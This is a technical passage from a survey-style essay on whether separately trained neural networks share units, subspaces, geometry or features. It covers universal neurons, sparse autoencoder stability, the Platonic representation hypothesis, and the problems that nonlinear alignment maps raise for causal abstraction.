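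| Emotional ratings of words | 0.032 | 9 of 12 |

The first row is evidence of convergence between networks, and the last five are evidence that features lie closer to neuron axes than expected by chance. Both effects are small and very consistent.

De Varda and colleagues also searched for the rotation that maximised agreement with each target. This rotation agreed better than the native axes for every model and target. Across all language-responsive voxels, agreement in the larger fMRI experiment was 0.037 for random axes, 0.044 for native axes and 0.057 for the best rotation. In the smaller experiment, it was 0.036, 0.047 and 0.067. In both experiments, the native axes improved on random axes by about a third as much as the best rotation did. The gap between the native axes and the best rotation was larger for comparisons with other models and with linguistic features. They therefore call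 the native axes "partially canonical".

They found that one rotation worked almost as well for all the linguistic tasks as a separate rotation for each. This doesn't necessarily mean that a different set of axes would be better overall for the models. The tasks contain only 23 target variables, and a residual stream has hundreds or thousands of axes, so a rotation can align a few axes with the targets and leave the rest arbitrary.

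Rotating the residual stream of an RMSNorm model and adjusting the neighbouring weights to compensate could lower its unit agreement with other models without changing the function it computes. The 0.02 difference therefore comes from how training arrived at the weights, not from the function. CKA is a reasonable measure for studying shared function, where this difference can be ignored, but the difference matters when studying whether the same training process produces the same units.

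### What the activation function contributes

The simplest explanation for privileged axes is that activation functions act on each unit separately. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) tested this by designing activation functions that single out directions other than the neuron axes. After training, activations clustered around the new directions instead of the neuron axes. Neuron axes therefore seem to be privileged only because standard activation functions single them out.

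Godfrey and colleagues tested how rotating activations affects interpretability, using network dissection, a method that checks how well a unit's activations match labelled visual concepts. They rotated the output of a residual block in three ImageNet classifiers and counted the units that matched a concept. The count fell as the rotation grew in a standard ResNet-50, which applies a ReLU at that point. It stayed level in a ResNet-50 trained without that ReLU and rose in ConvNeXt, which has no activation function there.

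One would expect this pattern if ReLU draws features towards neuron axes. However, the two networks without an activation function had far fewer interpretable units on any axes, so rotation could not reduce the number by as much. The ConvNeXt result also shows that native axes can be worse than random ones on this criterion.

Networks may also perform better with some axes than with others. In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) trained 180 networks on CIFAR-10 with an extra loss term that pushed one layer towards or away from the axes of a reference network. In every layer they tried, the networks pushed towards the reference were more accurate, and the gap was wider in deeper layers. But the extra term used a soft-matching score, which also falls when the geometry changes, so pushing a layer away from the reference's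 axes could also push it away from a useful geometry. A better control would push networks towards a rotated copy of the reference, which has the same geometry but different axes.

### Why separate networks might share axes

An activation function can explain why neuron axes differ from other directions, but not why two networks should put the same features on them. Yamins and Nayebi's contravariance theory offers an explanation based on the bends that ReLU introduces.

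The next layer's pre-activations depend linearly on this layer's pre-activations z, except that they bend where some unit's zⱼ crosses zero. Suppose a second network matches the first up to an affine map at both layers. Affine maps can stretch or tilt the activations but can't create or remove a bend, so the second network must bend at the same inputs as the first. One of its units must therefore cross zero exactly where zⱼ does, which makes that unit's pre-activation a multiple of zⱼ. In the two-unit example, the bends lie along the two neuron axes. A ReLU layer whose axes are turned by 45 degrees would bend along the diagonals instead, and no affine map at the next layer could make the two networks match.

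The argument covers only units used for the task, meaning units whose inputs fall on both sides of the bend and whose output the next layer uses. Widening the layer for the same task lowers the share of units guaranteed to match, so the theory doesn't predict the growth with width that Brown and colleagues looked for and didn't find.

Yamins and Nayebi also prove that in networks without redundant units, a linear match at the last layer generally forces the units of all earlier layers to match. Real networks seem to meet these conditions only in part. Yamins and Nayebi reproduce measurements from AlexNet-like networks trained from different seeds. Linear maps predict one network from another much better before each nonlinearity than after it, whereas a one-to-one match between units up to positive gains would survive the ReLU. We also can't use the version of the theorem for imperfect matches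 to work out how closely the units of real networks match, because it depends on a constant that the proof shows to exist but doesn't calculate.

In transformers, the theory predicts that attention heads and the units inside MLP blocks will match across networks, but that the residual stream will have no special axes. The small effect that de Varda and colleagues found in the residual stream therefore needs another explanation. The leading candidate is the Adam optimizer, which scales each weight's update separately and so depends on the choice of axes. Caples and Neuhaus (2024) attribute the residual stream's privileged basis to Adam.

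De Varda and colleagues suggest how this might lead models to converge. Adam also acts on the weights through which MLP units write to the stream. If a stream coordinate receives most of its input from a few MLP units, it may inherit their pattern of activation, and those units may have counterparts in other models for the reasons given in the contravariance theory. The effect is nearly absent before training, which fits this account but would also fit any other account in which training creates the axes. A direct test would be to train the same models with an optimiser that rotations don't affect, such as plain gradient descent, and then repeat the rotation test.

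### Interpretable neurons and comparisons across networks

Much interpretability research since the early 2020s has assumed that single neurons mix unrelated features, and has looked for meaningful directions instead. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. Several works from 2026 study individual neurons again.

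In *Language model circuits are sparse in the neuron basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that circuits traced through MLP neurons are as sparse as circuits built from sparse autoencoder features. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) argues that researchers should study neurons and circuits directly because they are already interpretable. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared MLP neurons with the features of transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to imitate an MLP block, and concluded that many of those features are "neurons in disguise".

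De Varda and colleagues found a related pattern in the residual stream. They fitted ridge readouts for their linguistic features and measured how unevenly the weights were spread over the units. In every model, the readouts relied on fewer units with the native axes than with randomly rotated ones. An L1 penalty, which sums the absolute values of the weights, would therefore tend to be lower for these features with the native axes, whereas rotation doesn't change an ordinary ridge penalty.

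All of this evidence is about features within a single network, so it doesn't show that a second network has the same neurons. One network may have a clear unit for width while another has a unit for area instead. Where units do match, though, the evidence makes the match more informative, because a researcher who knows what a neuron does in one network can predict what the matched neuron does in the other and test the prediction.

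Matching whole units can also hide partial agreement. If a neuron has one function when its activation is positive and another when it is negative, two networks might share only the first. A single correlation would combine both functions into one score. Splitting each unit into its positive and negative parts would allow each part to be matched separately.

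## Are shared representations shared as units, subspaces, geometry or features?

When researchers report that separately trained networks learn the same representation, they can mean at least four things. The networks may contain the same units, in a different order and with different gains. Their units may span the same subspace, so that each layer is an invertible linear function of the other. The inputs may have the same relative distances in both networks. Or the networks may have learned the same features (properties of the input) but spread them over their neurons differently.

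The fourth claim matters because of superposition, the hypothesis that a layer can represent more features than it has neurons if few features are active on any one input. Each neuron then responds to a mixture of features. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) contrasts existing alignment methods, which allow for differences such as rotation and scaling, with dictionary methods such as sparse autoencoders, which assume that the underlying features are sparse.

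| Claim | Differences it ignores | Typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| Same units | permutation, per-unit scaling | matched correlation |
| Same subspace | all invertible linear maps | CCA |
| Same geometry | orthogonal transformations, isotropic scaling | CKA |
| Same features | order and scale of the features, and how neurons mix them | matched correlation between recovered features |

### Three features in two neurons

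Suppose that each of six inputs activates exactly one of three features, z₁, z₂ and z₃, with a value of 1 or −1. Networks A and B both represent all three features with two neurons, while network C does not represent z₃.

| Network | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | z₁ + z₃ | z₂ + z₃ |
| B | z₁ − z₂ | z₁ + z₂ − z₃ |
| C | z₁ | z₂ |

In network A, the inputs lie on three lines through the origin, one for each feature, passing through (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). In network B, the lines pass through (1,1), (−1,1) and (0,−1). An observer who knows that only one feature is active at a time can tell from either network which feature it is and, up to a fixed factor, its value. The features recovered from A and B therefore match perfectly.

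| Comparison | A with B | A with C |
|---|---|---|
| Matched correlation of units | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| CCA, mean correlation | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Linear CKA | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| Shared features | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

All three measures of the raw activations put A closer to C, which lacks a feature, than to B, which has them all. The geometry of A and B differs because the activations for inputs with z₁ = 1 and those with z₃ = 1 are 45 degrees apart in A and 135 degrees apart in B. No linear map turns A into B either. Such a map would have to send (1,0) to (1,1) and (0,1) to (−1,1), and therefore (1,1) to (0,2), but the activations in B that correspond to (1,1) in A are (0,−1).

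*Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) derives the general rule for linear CKA. Let M be a network's mixing matrix, with one row per feature and one column per neuron. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, linear CKA on many inputs is the cosine of the angle between the two networks' matrices MMᵀ, so it depends only on how each network mixes the features. When two networks mix the same n features into m neurons independently and at random, the expected score is roughly m/(m + n), or about 0.09 for 1,000 features and 100 neurons.

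Independent random mixing is a pessimistic assumption, since similar training may lead to similar mixtures. But Liu and colleagues also found the reversal that network C illustrates in simulations. Some pairs of networks with partly different features scored higher than pairs with identical features, because the networks with identical features compressed them more heavily.

### Which claims imply which

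Two representations that match exactly in units or in geometry also share a subspace, because permutations, changes of gain and rotations are all invertible linear maps. But they can share a subspace without matching in either. They can also match in geometry but not in units, like the rectangle networks, or in units but not in geometry, like the stretched rhombus.

A shared subspace implies shared features if sparsity determines the features uniquely. Suppose a representation is X = ZM, where Z is the table of features and M is the mixing matrix. Applying an invertible linear map A gives XA = Z(MA), which has the same features and a different mixing matrix. If at most k features are active at once, the features are unique whenever every set of 2k rows of M is linearly independent. An invertible map preserves this independence.

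Networks A and B share features but not units, subspaces or geometry, so sharing features is the weakest of the four claims when matches are exact. This ranking doesn't hold for imperfect matches, since A and C have a higher CCA score than A and B but fewer features in common.

Under the strong conditions of Yamins and Nayebi's theorem, shared subspaces at two adjacent layers imply that the units also match. For softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, the theorem also rules out differences in gain between matched units.

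### Units that recur across networks

An early study of matching units, *Convergent Learning* by Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), compared four image classifiers based on AlexNet that differed only in their random starting points. All had an accuracy of just under 59 per cent on ImageNet. Li and colleagues correlated the units of one network with those in the same layer of another. They then paired the units, first letting several share a best partner and then requiring one-to-one pairs.

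In the first convolutional layer, which has 96 units, the units' correlations with their best partners ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3. Average correlations were highest in this layer and lowest in the fourth. Pairing units by mutual information, which also detects nonlinear dependence, gave similar pairs.

Both methods chose the same partner for many units, but where they disagreed, the one-to-one partner was often much worse. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might span a subspace for faces with six units and another with five, which would leave one unit without a counterpart. They conclude that networks share low-dimensional subspaces but not the particular units that span them.

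Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared the MLP neurons of five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds. Using 100 million tokens, they found each neuron's highest correlation with any neuron in another model. They then subtracted a rotated baseline, which is the neuron's highest correlation after they randomly mixed the other model's neurons within each layer. They called a neuron universal if this difference, averaged over the four other models, was above 0.5.

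In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3 per cent) were universal, compared with 4.2 per cent in GPT-2 small and 1.3 per cent in Pythia-160M. Universal neurons are usually inactive but occasionally respond strongly, and most have a clear interpretation. One, for example, is active when the previous token contains a comma. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five models through training and found that universal neurons appear early. More than 80 per cent remained universal at later checkpoints, and ablating them significantly increased the models' loss.

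These low percentages are best read as the share of neurons with very close matches, so they don't show that all the other neurons have arbitrary axes. A neuron whose best correlation with the mixed neurons is 0.3 counts as universal only if its correlation with a real neuron exceeds 0.8, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that no principled threshold exists. Read this way, their result is compatible with the small but consistent average advantage of native axes that de Varda and colleagues found.

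### Subspaces shared by groups of units

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, tested directly for shared subspaces. They defined a match as a pair of groups of units, one from each network, in which each unit's activation vector lies close to the span of the other group's vectors. A vector is close if the length of the part outside the span is at most a fraction ε of the vector's length. With ε = 0.5, the other group must account for at least 75 per cent of the vector's squared length.

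Combining two matches always gives another match, so there is a single largest one. The algorithm finds it by starting with all units in both layers and repeatedly removing those that fail the test until every remaining unit passes.

Wang and colleagues applied the method to VGG and ResNet classifiers trained from different starting points. In most convolutional layers of the deep networks, the largest match included almost no units. Layers near the input and output matched better, which they attribute to the networks having the same inputs and similar outputs. Even in those layers, matches of only a handful of units were rare.

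A low score doesn't rule out the shared subspaces that Li and colleagues describe, because the test accepts or rejects whole units and can miss shared directions that run across many of them. Networks A and B have one of their two dimensions in common, the direction z₁ − z₂, which is B's first unit. Each of A's units has 75 per cent of its squared length outside B's span, so the algorithm removes both for any ε below 0.87. B's units then have nothing left to match, and the largest match is empty even though the mean canonical correlation is 0.5.

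In *Subspace Match Probably Does Not Accurately Assess the Similarity of Learned Representations*, Johnson (2019) makes a different objection, that two layers can have a subspace match of zero and still be isomorphic as vector spaces. This is true, but isomorphism is weak evidence of similarity, because any two subspaces of equal dimension are isomorphic, whatever their units respond to.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

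The best-known recent claim of convergence is about geometry. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. It describes a representation by the inner products between the vectors that represent different inputs.

Huh and colleagues' theoretical argument concerns an idealised world of discrete events that a network can observe as images, text or some other kind of data. Some contrastive learners learn to distinguish observations that occur close together in time from unrelated ones. Huh and colleagues show that the best inner product for this task is, up to a constant, the pointwise mutual information of the two observations, which is the logarithm of how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. If each kind of observation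 preserves all the information about an event, this quantity is the same for images and text, so both kinds of network arrive at the same geometry. Real captions leave out much of what is in an image. In line with this, they found that more detailed captions aligned better with vision models.

The main experiments in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" test a weaker claim than shared geometry. They use the mutual nearest-neighbour score, which is the average fraction of an input's k nearest neighbours that are the same in both networks. Distances can change without affecting the score, as long as each input keeps the same neighbours. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more downstream tasks were more similar to one another by this score.

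Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models using 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. Better language models aligned more closely with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1. At that score, an image and its caption share on average about 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours, compared with 0.1 by chance.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, repeated the comparison on 204 pairs of vision and language models. They point out that larger models can get inflated scores because wider layers have higher chance levels and deeper models offer more pairs of layers from which to report the best match. To correct for both, they repeatedly shuffled the pairing of images and captions and recomputed the best score each time. They set a score to zero if it didn't exceed the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores, and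 rescaled the rest so that a perfect match remained 1.

| Measure | Correlation with language-model capability, raw | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them. CKA with a narrow Gaussian kernel, which compares only nearby inputs, also showed no alignment after the correction. They call their revised claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. It is weaker than the original, since a shared geometry implies shared neighbours but not the reverse. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also reports a link between performance and similarity only for the nearest-neighbour score.

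The correction shows that the rise in raw CKA is poor evidence that global geometries converge, but they may still do so. The widest layers had eight times as many units as there were inputs, and two independent Gaussian noise matrices of that shape would have a CKA of about 0.89. The chance level is lower for real activations, but a test with many more inputs than units would be more decisive.

Even a perfect match in geometry might not mean that two networks represent the same things. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that covariance-based measures can't solve what philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose an internal state responds to horses and to cows seen in the dark. Correlations alone can't show whether it represents horses and is sometimes wrong, or represents "horse, or cow seen in the dark" and is always right.

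### Undoing superposition before comparing

Superposition might explain why larger models look more similar. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models compress their features less, so the similarities between inputs are less distorted. They also note that linear projections tend to preserve neighbourhoods better than long distances, which would fit Gröger and colleagues' results. If this explanation is right, comparing recovered features should reveal similarity that comparing raw activations misses.

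In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) tested this idea for unit matching. If one neuron carries a single feature and another mixes that feature equally with n − 1 others, their correlation is only 1/√n, or 0.58 when n is 3. They trained pairs of small networks to compress 64 sparse features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons. The two networks in each pair mixed their common features differently, and almost no neuron's mixture had a similarity above 0.5 to any mixture in the other network.

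They then trained a sparse autoencoder separately on each network and applied soft matching to the autoencoders' latents, which are learned units that each represent one dictionary direction. The score rose sharply for 16 and 32 neurons, and approached 1 for 32, where both networks represented nearly all the features. It fell for 8 neurons, perhaps because the two networks represented different features.

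Results for full-sized image classifiers were mixed. Between two seeds of a vision transformer, latents matched better than neurons in both layers tested. In ResNet-50, they matched better in a late layer but worse in a middle one. When Longon and colleagues used linear regression instead, predicting one network's latents from the other's usually worked worse than predicting neurons from neurons. They attribute this to reconstruction errors in both autoencoders. Predicting neurons from latents generally worked better, and using latents to predict one person's fMRI responses to images improved prediction by 13.9 per cent for ResNet-50 and 3.5 per cent for the transformer.

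Liu and colleagues report a similar gain for two pretrained vision models, DINO and CLIP. In most layers, one model's latents predicted the other model's activations better than the first model's raw activations did. However, they trained the autoencoders jointly to reconstruct both models' activations from each model's latents, which is almost the same prediction that the test measures. Longon and colleagues trained their autoencoders separately, which makes their test fairer, but these autoencoders might still create new structure instead of recovering features that the networks use.

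### Dictionaries that disagree about one network

The main objection to comparing features is that they come from a fitted dictionary, and different fits to the same network give different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. They paired the latents one to one using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the assignment with the highest total similarity. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, in both the encoder and decoder weights.

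By this criterion, two autoencoders with about 32,000 latents each shared 42 per cent of them in a layer of Pythia-160M. Two with about 131,000 latents each shared 30 per cent in Llama 3 8B. Agreement fell as dictionaries grew and rose with longer training. It was higher for ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty than for TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of active latents. Some unshared latents had clear interpretations, so an interpretable latent may not recur in another autoencoder.

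Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and compared decoder directions, again with a threshold of 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in another run 75 per cent of the time, but most reappeared either almost always or almost never. Removing stable latents damaged reconstruction and next-token prediction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

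The unstable latents spanned similar subspaces across runs even though the individual features differed, much as Li and colleagues found for neurons. Gerasimov and colleagues infer that the autoencoders often find the same region of activation space and divide it differently.

A deeper problem is that the units can change with the size of the dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) describes a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, while a larger one might have nine, one for each combination. Both describe the same activations, but sparsity favours the larger dictionary because it can describe a blue square with one active latent instead of two.

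The usual matching rule can hide this difference. If the colour and shape directions are orthogonal and equally long, the "blue square" direction has a cosine of 0.71 with "blue", just above the threshold for a match. But if all nine colour-shape combinations are equally common, the activations of the two latents correlate at only 0.5. The three-feature example has the same ambiguity. An observer who allowed two features to be active at once could explain the activations (1,1) in network A as z₁ and z₂ together, without a third feature.

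Leask and colleagues found missing and composite features in real models. They inserted latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones for GPT-2 and Gemma 2. Latents without a close counterpart in the smaller dictionary tended to improve its reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary was missing something. They also trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first, and it split many latents into simpler parts. For example, a latent for Einstein split into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

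Claims about shared features therefore need a baseline from within each network. Gerasimov and colleagues note that researchers have identified corresponding latents across different language-model architectures. An overlap of 40 per cent between two networks, for example, would mean little on its own. It would be evidence that the networks differ if two dictionaries for the same network overlapped by 90 per cent, but not if those dictionaries also overlapped by about 40 per cent. Both comparisons would have to match latents by their activations on the same inputs, because decoder directions from different networks have no common axes.

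## How much nonlinearity can be allowed before any two representations count as the same?

Networks A and B in the three-feature example represent the same features, yet no linear map turns one representation into the other. A measure that counts them as the same must therefore be invariant to some nonlinear maps. Choosing which ones to allow is hard, because the largest classes of maps make almost every pair of representations equivalent.

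### One-to-one maps and continuous maps

A measure that is unchanged by every one-to-one map counts two layers as the same whenever both keep all inputs distinct, because such a map can send each input's activations in one layer to its activations in the other. Two layers can differ only if at least one of them gives different inputs the same activations. For example, the rhombus X and the network W differ because W gives inputs 1 and 3 the same activations, (0,1).

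Large networks rarely map different inputs to the same representation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, ignoring rounding, every layer of a randomly initialised transformer almost surely keeps all inputs distinct. So if any nonlinear map is allowed, a trained transformer whose layers also keep inputs distinct would count as the same as its untrained version.

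Requiring the map to be continuous doesn't help with finite data, because in two or more dimensions a continuous invertible map can carry any n distinct points to any other n distinct points. In the plane, we can move the points one at a time, first moving aside any other point that occupies the target. Finitely many points can't block every route across the plane, so some path to the target avoids all the others. We can drag the plane like a rubber sheet along a thin strip around this path, leaving everything outside the strip in place. Together, these moves form one continuous invertible map. The argument fails on a line, where points can't pass each other.

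If continuous maps are allowed, two representations with at least two units each can count as the same for any finite number of inputs, so recording more inputs doesn't help. Invertible linear maps cause a similar problem only when a layer has about as many units as there are inputs, and recording more inputs solves it.

Continuity matters when there are infinitely many inputs. A continuous invertible map of the plane can match the six inputs of networks A and B. But if each feature could take every value from −1 to 1, the activations would form six arms around the origin, and such a map could only preserve or reverse the order of the arms. The arm between those for positive z₁ and positive z₂ is the one for positive z₃ in A but negative z₃ in B, so no such map can match the two networks.

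### Matching any network to any algorithm

The same problem arises when researchers ask whether a network implements a particular algorithm. Causal abstraction is a framework for testing this by intervening on the network. In one task that Sutter and colleagues use, the network completes sentences about two people. If a sentence introduces Juana and Kristi and ends with "Kristi gave it to", the right answer is "Juana". A simple algorithm for this task uses one internal variable to record whether the repeated name is the first or the second, then outputs the other name.

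To test whether a network uses this variable, researchers run it on one sentence and record a layer's activations. An invertible function called an alignment map turns these activations into new coordinates. The researchers replace some of these coordinates with their values for a second sentence, apply the inverse map, and let the network finish. They then make the same swap in the algorithm. The interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of cases in which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. The class of permitted alignment maps acts as an invariance group because it determines which changes of coordinates the test ignores.

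Sutter and colleagues prove that if the alignment map can be any invertible function, a perfect map exists between any algorithm and any network that meet five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Every layer keeps distinct inputs distinct.
- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output, even if no input produces those activations.
- The network has room for a separate coordinate for each of the algorithm's variables, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
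- The network solves the task.

The proof builds the map in two steps. It first gives each activation vector that an input can produce a code in which every coordinate identifies the whole vector. This is possible because there are only countably many such vectors, while a coordinate can take uncountably many values. Any one coordinate is then enough to determine the value of the algorithm's variable.

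Swapping a coordinate between two inputs usually produces a mixed code that no single input produces. This code still determines the algorithm's answer, and the construction has not yet assigned it an activation vector, so we can choose one that makes the network give that answer. Uncountably many vectors lead to each answer, so every mixed code can have its own vector and the map stays one-to-one. The map is in effect a lookup table for the algorithm's answers, and the rest of the network only has to be able to produce them.

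Sutter and colleagues learned such maps in practice, using reversible neural networks to align an algorithm with Pythia language models of 31 million to 410 million parameters. With these maps, accuracy on the sentence task was 100 per cent for randomly initialised models of every size. The two smallest models never learned the task, but the algorithm could still be aligned with them less accurately after training. The largest model began to learn the task at about training step 3,000, yet an eight-layer alignment map was nearly perfect at every step. Orthogonal maps came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model.

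The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it doesn't cover the untrained models. This assumption matters when a swap changes nothing, because applying the map and then its inverse leaves the network's answer unchanged. When a swap produces a mixed code, the map can supply the answer even if the network is untrained.

Flexible maps can also erase informative differences. In a small network that computed whether two pairs of objects showed the same relation, orthogonal maps aligned the algorithm much less well with the third layer than with earlier ones. Nonlinear maps aligned it almost perfectly with every layer. Sutter and colleagues call this problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Linear maps may miss information that a network encodes nonlinearly, but once we allow nonlinear maps, we have no principled way to trade complexity against accuracy.

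### Restricting the map to linear functions

Allowing only simple maps doesn't fully solve this problem, because even linear maps can find variables that a network doesn't use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) call them parasite features. They arise when one direction separates the inputs by some property and a different direction controls the output.

Suppose a language model has a unit g that is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one, and has no outgoing weights. A second unit, n, makes the next verb singular when it is negative and plural when it is positive. All the subjects are singular, so n is always −1. The pair (g, 3g − n) is an invertible linear function of (g, n), so we can use it as new coordinates. If we change g from −1 to 1 and hold 3g − n fixed, n rises from −1 to 5 and the verb becomes plural. If we change g from 1 to −1 instead, n falls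 from −1 to −7 and the verb stays singular. Every swap between genders therefore fits the rule "singular after a man, plural after a woman", even though gender has no effect on the model's verbs.

A rotation can't do this as easily. If the new axis makes an angle θ with the g axis, swapping the coordinate along it changes n by sin 2θ, which is at most 1. In this example, a change of 1 brings n to the boundary at 0 but not across it. A rotation could move n across the boundary if n started closer to it. *Parasite Features* proves that one can also find parasite features using rotations, but under stricter conditions.

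The experiments used a rotation followed by a linear map of just two coordinates. In Pythia-1B, these maps made a subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural on held-out sentences, more strongly than rotations alone did.

A second experiment tested a more plausible variable, the carry in addition. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one into the tens column. If Llama 3.1 8B has a variable for this, replacing its value with the value from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but the slightly larger class of maps succeeded. However, deleting the two dimensions it used lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while deleting random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.1 per cent on average. Within these two dimensions, the direction that separated the inputs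 was perpendicular to the one that changed the answer. For genuine subject-verb agreement, the two directions could line up. The small drop isn't conclusive by itself, because models can sometimes compensate for deleted components, but together with the geometry it is good evidence that the variable is spurious.

### Requiring the map to work on new inputs

Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a version of this problem decades ago, arguing that almost any physical system implements any computation if any mapping from physical states to computational states is allowed. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) connect these arguments to Sutter and colleagues' theorem. Geiger and colleagues define implementation relative to a stated class of maps and accept that it becomes trivial when the class is unrestricted. But they argue that a claim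 of implementation explains little unless it helps predict what the system will do in new cases.

For example, a child may correctly judge whether two shapes match in the same way as two faces. If the child has learned a general algorithm for comparing relations, they should be able to do the same with a pair of arrows. If they can't, the algorithm was the wrong explanation, however well it fitted the original cases. Geiger and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who found that variables located with linear maps helped predict how models behave on new variants of a task.

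Similarity measures can use the same test by fitting a map on some inputs and scoring it on others. This deals with the rubber-sheet construction because we dragged the original points along arbitrary paths, so there is no reason to expect a new point to land in the right place.

Testing maps on held-out inputs excludes more of them when those inputs differ more from the training data. Sutter and colleagues' maps worked on held-out sentences, but accuracy was low when the test sentences contained only names absent from training, apparently because the maps had memorised facts about particular names. Parasite features are harder to exclude this way. The gender map worked on new sentences because the model encodes gender, even though it doesn't use gender to choose the verb's number.

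### Justifying the map by how networks encode information

Another way to restrict the map is to argue that networks encode information in a particular form. If features lie in linear subspaces, for instance, linear maps are enough to find them. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to believe that the features in question are encoded this way. But a study that uses only linear maps can't provide that reason, since it would miss any other kind of code. In their own comparison, the accuracy of orthogonal maps followed the Pythia model's performance more closely than the accuracy of nonlinear maps did. This may be evidence for linear codes, but they say they can't give a formal argument for why it should be.

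Researchers similarly disputed how complex a readout could be before it learned the task itself. They proposed controls for memorisation, plots of accuracy against complexity, and penalties on the length of the readout's description, but never agreed on a solution. Measuring usable information requires the analyst to state which readouts are allowed, but the choice is still left to the analyst.

A less circular way to justify a limit is to allow only maps that the network's remaining layers could compute. If a code takes an eight-layer map to decode, a network with two layers left probably can't use it. A linear code needs the least further computation, which is why Geiger and colleagues think the focus on linear maps is partly justified. They know of no causal variable with a nonlinear code in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks do have such codes.

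### Pieces and holes at a chosen scale

We could also stop fitting maps and compare properties that every continuous invertible map preserves. Such a map can bend or stretch a shape, but it can't join separate pieces or open or close holes. A figure 8 is one connected piece with two holes, while a circle has one hole and a line segment has none. But a table of activations is a finite set of separate points, so the analyst has to decide which points to connect.

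Persistent homology does this at every scale. It links any two points whose distance is at most α, and fills in a triangle whenever three points are all linked. It records when each piece or hole appears and disappears as α grows. Those that last over a wide range of α are more likely to reflect the underlying shape. *Symmetric Divergence and Normalized Similarity* (Wang and Hu, 2026) explains that the computation works directly on the matrix of distances.

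The rhombus has sides of 3.16 and diagonals of 2 and 6. Its four points form three pieces at α = 2 and one piece at α = 3.16. By then the short diagonal has already linked two corners, so both triangles fill in at once and no hole appears. Tripling the gain of unit 2 turns the rhombus into a square with sides of 4.24 and diagonals of 6. The square's sides enclose a hole from α = 4.24 until the diagonals fill it at α = 6. The stretch therefore changed the estimated number of holes, even though a linear stretch can't change the actual number in any shape.

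On finite data, the method is exactly invariant to rotations, like other measures based on distances. If the inputs sample a smooth shape densely enough, the method correctly estimates the shape's pieces and holes over some range of α. The density needed depends on how unevenly a map has stretched the shape.

One can also link each input to its k nearest neighbours and measure distance by the number of links between two inputs. *Topological Simplification in Predictive Coding Networks* (2026) does this for synthetic data, then counts pieces and holes at one fixed scale. This removes the effect of isotropic scaling, but the analyst must choose k and the scale, and the neighbours still depend on the original distances. For example, input 4 is the nearest neighbour of input 2 in the rhombus but the farthest from it in the square.

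### Between topology and geometry

Lin and Kriegeskorte, in *The Topology and Geometry of Neural Representations*, treat topology and geometry as two ends of a continuum. They take the distances d between inputs, as in RSA, and apply

GT(d) = 0 if d ≤ l, (d − l)/(u − l) if l < d < u, and 1 if d ≥ u.

The lower threshold l removes differences between small distances, which may be mostly noise. The upper threshold u removes differences between large distances, because once two inputs are easy to distinguish, moving them further apart adds little. The method keeps the full geometry if l is zero and u is the largest distance, but only which inputs are neighbours if l and u are almost equal.

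These summaries were tested on fMRI recordings from 24 people who viewed 62 images. The task was to identify which of eight visual regions a person's data came from by comparing it with the other people's averages. The distances were ranked, and the thresholds l and u were set as fractions of the ranking. The best values were l = 0.40 and u = 0.65, so about a quarter of the range was enough to identify regions. However, topological summaries did not differ significantly from geometric ones, and summaries that kept only the closest neighbours did worse than both.

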